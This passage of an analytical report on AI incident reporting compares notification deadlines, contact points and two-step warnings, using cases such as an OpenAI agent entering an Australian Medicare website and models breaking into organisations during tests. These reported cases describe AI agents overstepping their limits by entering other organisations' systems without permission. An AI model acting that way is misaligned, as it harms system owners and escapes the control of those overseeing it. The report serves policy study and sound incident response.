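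Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April.

The time between an incident and its public announcement is a poor measure of how promptly a company warns the people affected. In the Medicare case that gap was 97 days, and OpenAI's delay in writing to the agency accounted for 29 of them. Another company might take 90 days to discover an incident, telephone the victim within the hour and announce it a week later. The gap would be the same, but that company would have warned the victim far more promptly. A fair comparison needs the date each company discovered an incident and the date it told the people affected, and a reporting rule could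 require both.

### When to tell the police

Sometimes the danger comes from the user. In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content, and the company banned it. Some employees wanted to tell the Canadian police, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026, but the company concluded that the account did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that same month, and OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Tom's Hardware reports that the province has since sued OpenAI and Altman.

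OpenAI's test requires the danger to be both credible and imminent. Staff can at least try to judge from what a person writes whether she means it, but a company that sees only her conversations will seldom know when she will act. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the danger may well not have been imminent in June. After banning the account, the company could also no longer use it to see whether the danger was growing, although the person could open another one. A test that requires imminence works better for somebody who can keep monitoring the person.

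The police had been called to the attacker's home several times over concerns about mental health, which OpenAI did not know. As at Hixon level crossing, different organisations had different pieces of relevant information. Nobody can say that combining them would have prevented the attack, and hindsight makes the account look more distinctive than it may have been.

There is a serious case for a high threshold. Many people write violent fiction or describe angry thoughts that they will never act on. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the owners would go on to attack someone. If it reported them all, it would also send the police the names of 998 people over words they typed in private. Police visits would frighten or harm some of them, and others would stop confiding in anyone. The company could reduce this harm by reporting only users who name a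 target, a method or a plan, whether or not they mention a date. If 50 users met that test, including both future attackers, one report in 25 would be justified, compared with one in 500.

OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria and would now refer such an account, and that it would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. The direct contact may help as much as the new criteria, because staff can call an officer they know, describe a borderline case without naming the user, and ask whether the police would want to know more.

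### Contact points that work

An institution that wants outside warnings needs a contact point, a named office or person ready to receive them. In the Optus case, the company wrote to an address that the department no longer used. OpenAI's email in the Medicare case reached a live inbox, but one unsuited to urgent messages. An institution can guard against the first failure by forwarding mail from a retired address for a year or so, and against the second by replying automatically with an emergency telephone number.

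Infectious disease has a better arrangement. Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, each country must have a National Focal Point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. The WHO keeps its own contact points ready in return. When a country learns of a possibly serious event, the procedure has four steps:

1. Its health authorities assess the event, within 48 hours of an urgent report.
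2. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO.
3. The Focal Point notifies the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
4. The country keeps sending details, such as laboratory results and numbers of cases, as it learns them.

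The test in the second step would suit AI incidents because an event can qualify partly for being unusual. For an AI incident, the criteria might be whether it was serious, was unexpected, affected somebody else's systems, and could happen again elsewhere. The Medicare case did little harm but meets the other three criteria.

The rules also apply when the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as the press. It can ask the country to verify the report, and the country must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. This is close to the verified receipt discussed earlier, but it depends on the country's willingness to answer. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan reported in public sources. Chinese officials replied on 3 January. A permanent contact point removes the excuse that nobody knew whom to call, but a government may still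 delay its reply if it fears damage to its trade.

American nuclear power stations work to much shorter limits. Operators must be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications. They must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes, and the federal regulator within an hour of the declaration. The lowest of the four emergency classes covers "unusual events", which need not involve a leak. The first notice can be short because operators choose the class from a prepared list and the recipients have already agreed what each class means. Stations also agree with state and local authorities how to verify messages, and test the lines to them every month.

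The notification limit would mean little without the limit on declaring an emergency. If the clock started only at the declaration, an operator who was unsure could keep investigating for hours and still meet the deadline. OpenAI's validation, for example, had no such limit and took 29 days.

An AI company can't keep a direct line to every organisation whose systems its agents might reach. But it could agree on a contact point with the cyber agency in each country where it operates, and those agencies usually know how to contact a hospital or a ministry at night. The company should still notify the affected organisation directly where possible, since a relayed message is more likely to get lost.

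### Current reporting deadlines

The rules for AI incidents are new, and only some are in force. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. Developers of general-purpose models can choose to follow the European Union's code of practice to meet their duties under its AI Act. OpenAI's framework of September 2026 is also voluntary. The time limits given for it below come from Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

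| Rule | Time limit | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Must the recipient confirm receipt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | The Act does not require it |
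| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, in the governor's summary | The state government | The summary mentions no such duty |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The code does not require it |
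| Australia (proposed) | Not yet fixed | Not yet fixed | The government | Not yet fixed |
| OpenAI's framework | 6 or 12 business days, with no fixed limit for complex cases | Not clear from published accounts | The public | Does not apply |

CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australian ministers have spoken of mandatory and immediate reports. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the planned standards as requiring "rapid notification". Either term could mean an hour or a week, and the government has not yet said which. It has promised that the standards will specify a proper way to notify it, which would rule out emailing the tips inbox, as happened before.

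In the Medicare case, a notification period starting on 12 August would have ended on 15 August under a 72-hour limit, 17 August under a five-day limit and 27 August under a 15-day limit, all well before 10 September. But probably none of these rules would have applied. SB 53 covers incidents involving death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. An agent taking spending statistics from a website seems to fall outside it, and New York's law also focuses on very serious harm. The EU's five-day rule might fit the event better, but the model was unreleased and the victim was in Australia.

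Lawmakers who want to hear about the next Medicare case would therefore gain more from a lower threshold than from a shorter deadline. A lower threshold would bring in many more reports, and officials would need enough staff to read them. They could ask for a short form for incidents that caused little harm and a full report for the rest.

Under most of these rules, the report also goes to a government or the public, not to the person whose system the agent entered. A developer could report to California on time and never tell the hospital. OpenAI's framework puts cases that affect outsiders on its slowest track, where the company says it will publish "an initial notice as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on that track (The Korea Times). A slow public account may be right for such a case if the people affected were told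 long before, so a company needs a separate, much shorter deadline for telling them.

### Verifying first

The case for checking the facts before telling anyone is stronger than OpenAI's use of it suggests. Early findings are often wrong, and a company that names the wrong victim or reports a theft that never happened will be harder to believe next time. The recipient may also take drastic action. A hospital told that an agent is in its appointment system might shut the system down and turn patients away, then learn that evening that the agent had been looking at a copy.

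The need for secrecy can be another reason to wait. Anyone who reads a notice describing an unrepaired flaw learns how to get in. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says AI has cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. On that estimate, publishing a flaw a day before its repair could be worse than saying nothing.

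This objection applies mainly to public disclosure. A private warning lets the owner repair the flaw, so Burke's figure is a reason to send one quickly. For at least 34 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government website that was still online, and anyone else might have found it. A private message can also leak, so the first notice should leave out the details of the flaw and offer them over a secure channel.

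Waiting can also destroy evidence, because many organisations delete their logs after a fixed period. If Services Australia had kept its logs for 90 days, OpenAI's email would have arrived about a week before the relevant ones were deleted. The developer also often can't complete its checks alone, because some of the evidence is in the victim's system. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing on 22 September.

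Some invented figures show when it pays to wait. Suppose that a needless warning costs the recipient $5,000 in staff time, and that each day's delay in reporting a real break-in costs $1,000. Let *q* be the chance that a suspected break-in is real, and *D* the number of days that verification would take. It is better to warn at once when

1,000*qD* > 5,000(1 − *q*).

An immediate warning is worthwhile if the chance that the incident happened is above about 15% when verification takes 29 days, or above about 71% when it takes two days. Checking first is therefore reasonable when it is quick, but it should have a time limit. A developer could, for example, give its investigators 24 hours and then send the warning unless they have shown that nothing happened. If the agent may still be active, a day's delay costs far more than $1,000, and the developer should call at once.

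### A notice in two steps

The usual answer to this dilemma is for the company to send a short warning early, labelled as preliminary, and a verified account later. The health regulations and the EU code both work this way. Under the EU code, a developer follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Larkfield's first notice to the hospital, by telephone and then in writing, might run:

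> "This is Helen Marsh, duty incident commander at Larkfield. One of our AI agents appears to have entered your appointment system at about 2 a.m. today without permission. We have stopped it. We do not know yet whether it copied anything, or whether it was the only one. Please keep all your logs from yesterday onwards and change the passwords for that system. You can check that this call is genuine by ringing our main number, which is on our website, and asking for me. We will update you by noon tomorrow, even if we have not finished investigating."

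Before anyone has verified Marsh's story, the hospital can do everything she asks without much harm if she is wrong. The call is also harder to misunderstand than OpenAI's email was, because it separates what Larkfield has found from what it doesn't know. Marsh should not end the call until someone responsible for the system has repeated the warning back to her.

If OpenAI had sent such a notice on 12 August and the agency had responded as quickly as it actually did, the website would have gone offline around 18 August, four weeks earlier than it did. OpenAI would also have had less chance to mislead the agency about the credentials. It could truthfully have written "We do not know whether it took any passwords", which would have been enough reason for the agency to change them. But a two-step notice to the same inbox could still have waited 35 hours, and the agency might still have graded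 it "low".

Optus emailed an early notice in September 2025, but it mentioned only ten failed calls. Even if the email had gone to the right address, an official might have thought it described a small fault that the company had already repaired. Readers can mistake an early figure for a total, so Optus would have done better to write that it knew of at least ten failed calls, was still counting and would send a new figure in two hours.

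The first notice can also contain too little detail to act on, as the FBI's did when it contacted the Democratic National Committee. A preliminary notice should include at least a time, a system and something to look for. If the company has none of these, it probably needs to spend a few more hours finding them, but if it believes the agent is still inside, it should say so without waiting.

The method works less well when the warning is about a person. A hospital that changes its passwords needlessly loses an hour or two, but if a preliminary notice gives someone's name to the police, the second notice may not undo the effects, even if it clears her completely. For users like the one at Tumbler Ridge, the company should therefore first discuss the case without naming anyone, unless it believes an attack may be close.

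The second notice needs a deadline as firm as the first, because a company that has sent its early warning may feel less urgency about following up. If the promised update does not arrive, the recipient should phone the sender, so it needs a number to call. It should also keep its precautions in place. After several days without news, a hospital may conclude that the incident was minor, when Larkfield's investigators may only be busy with the other companies on their list.
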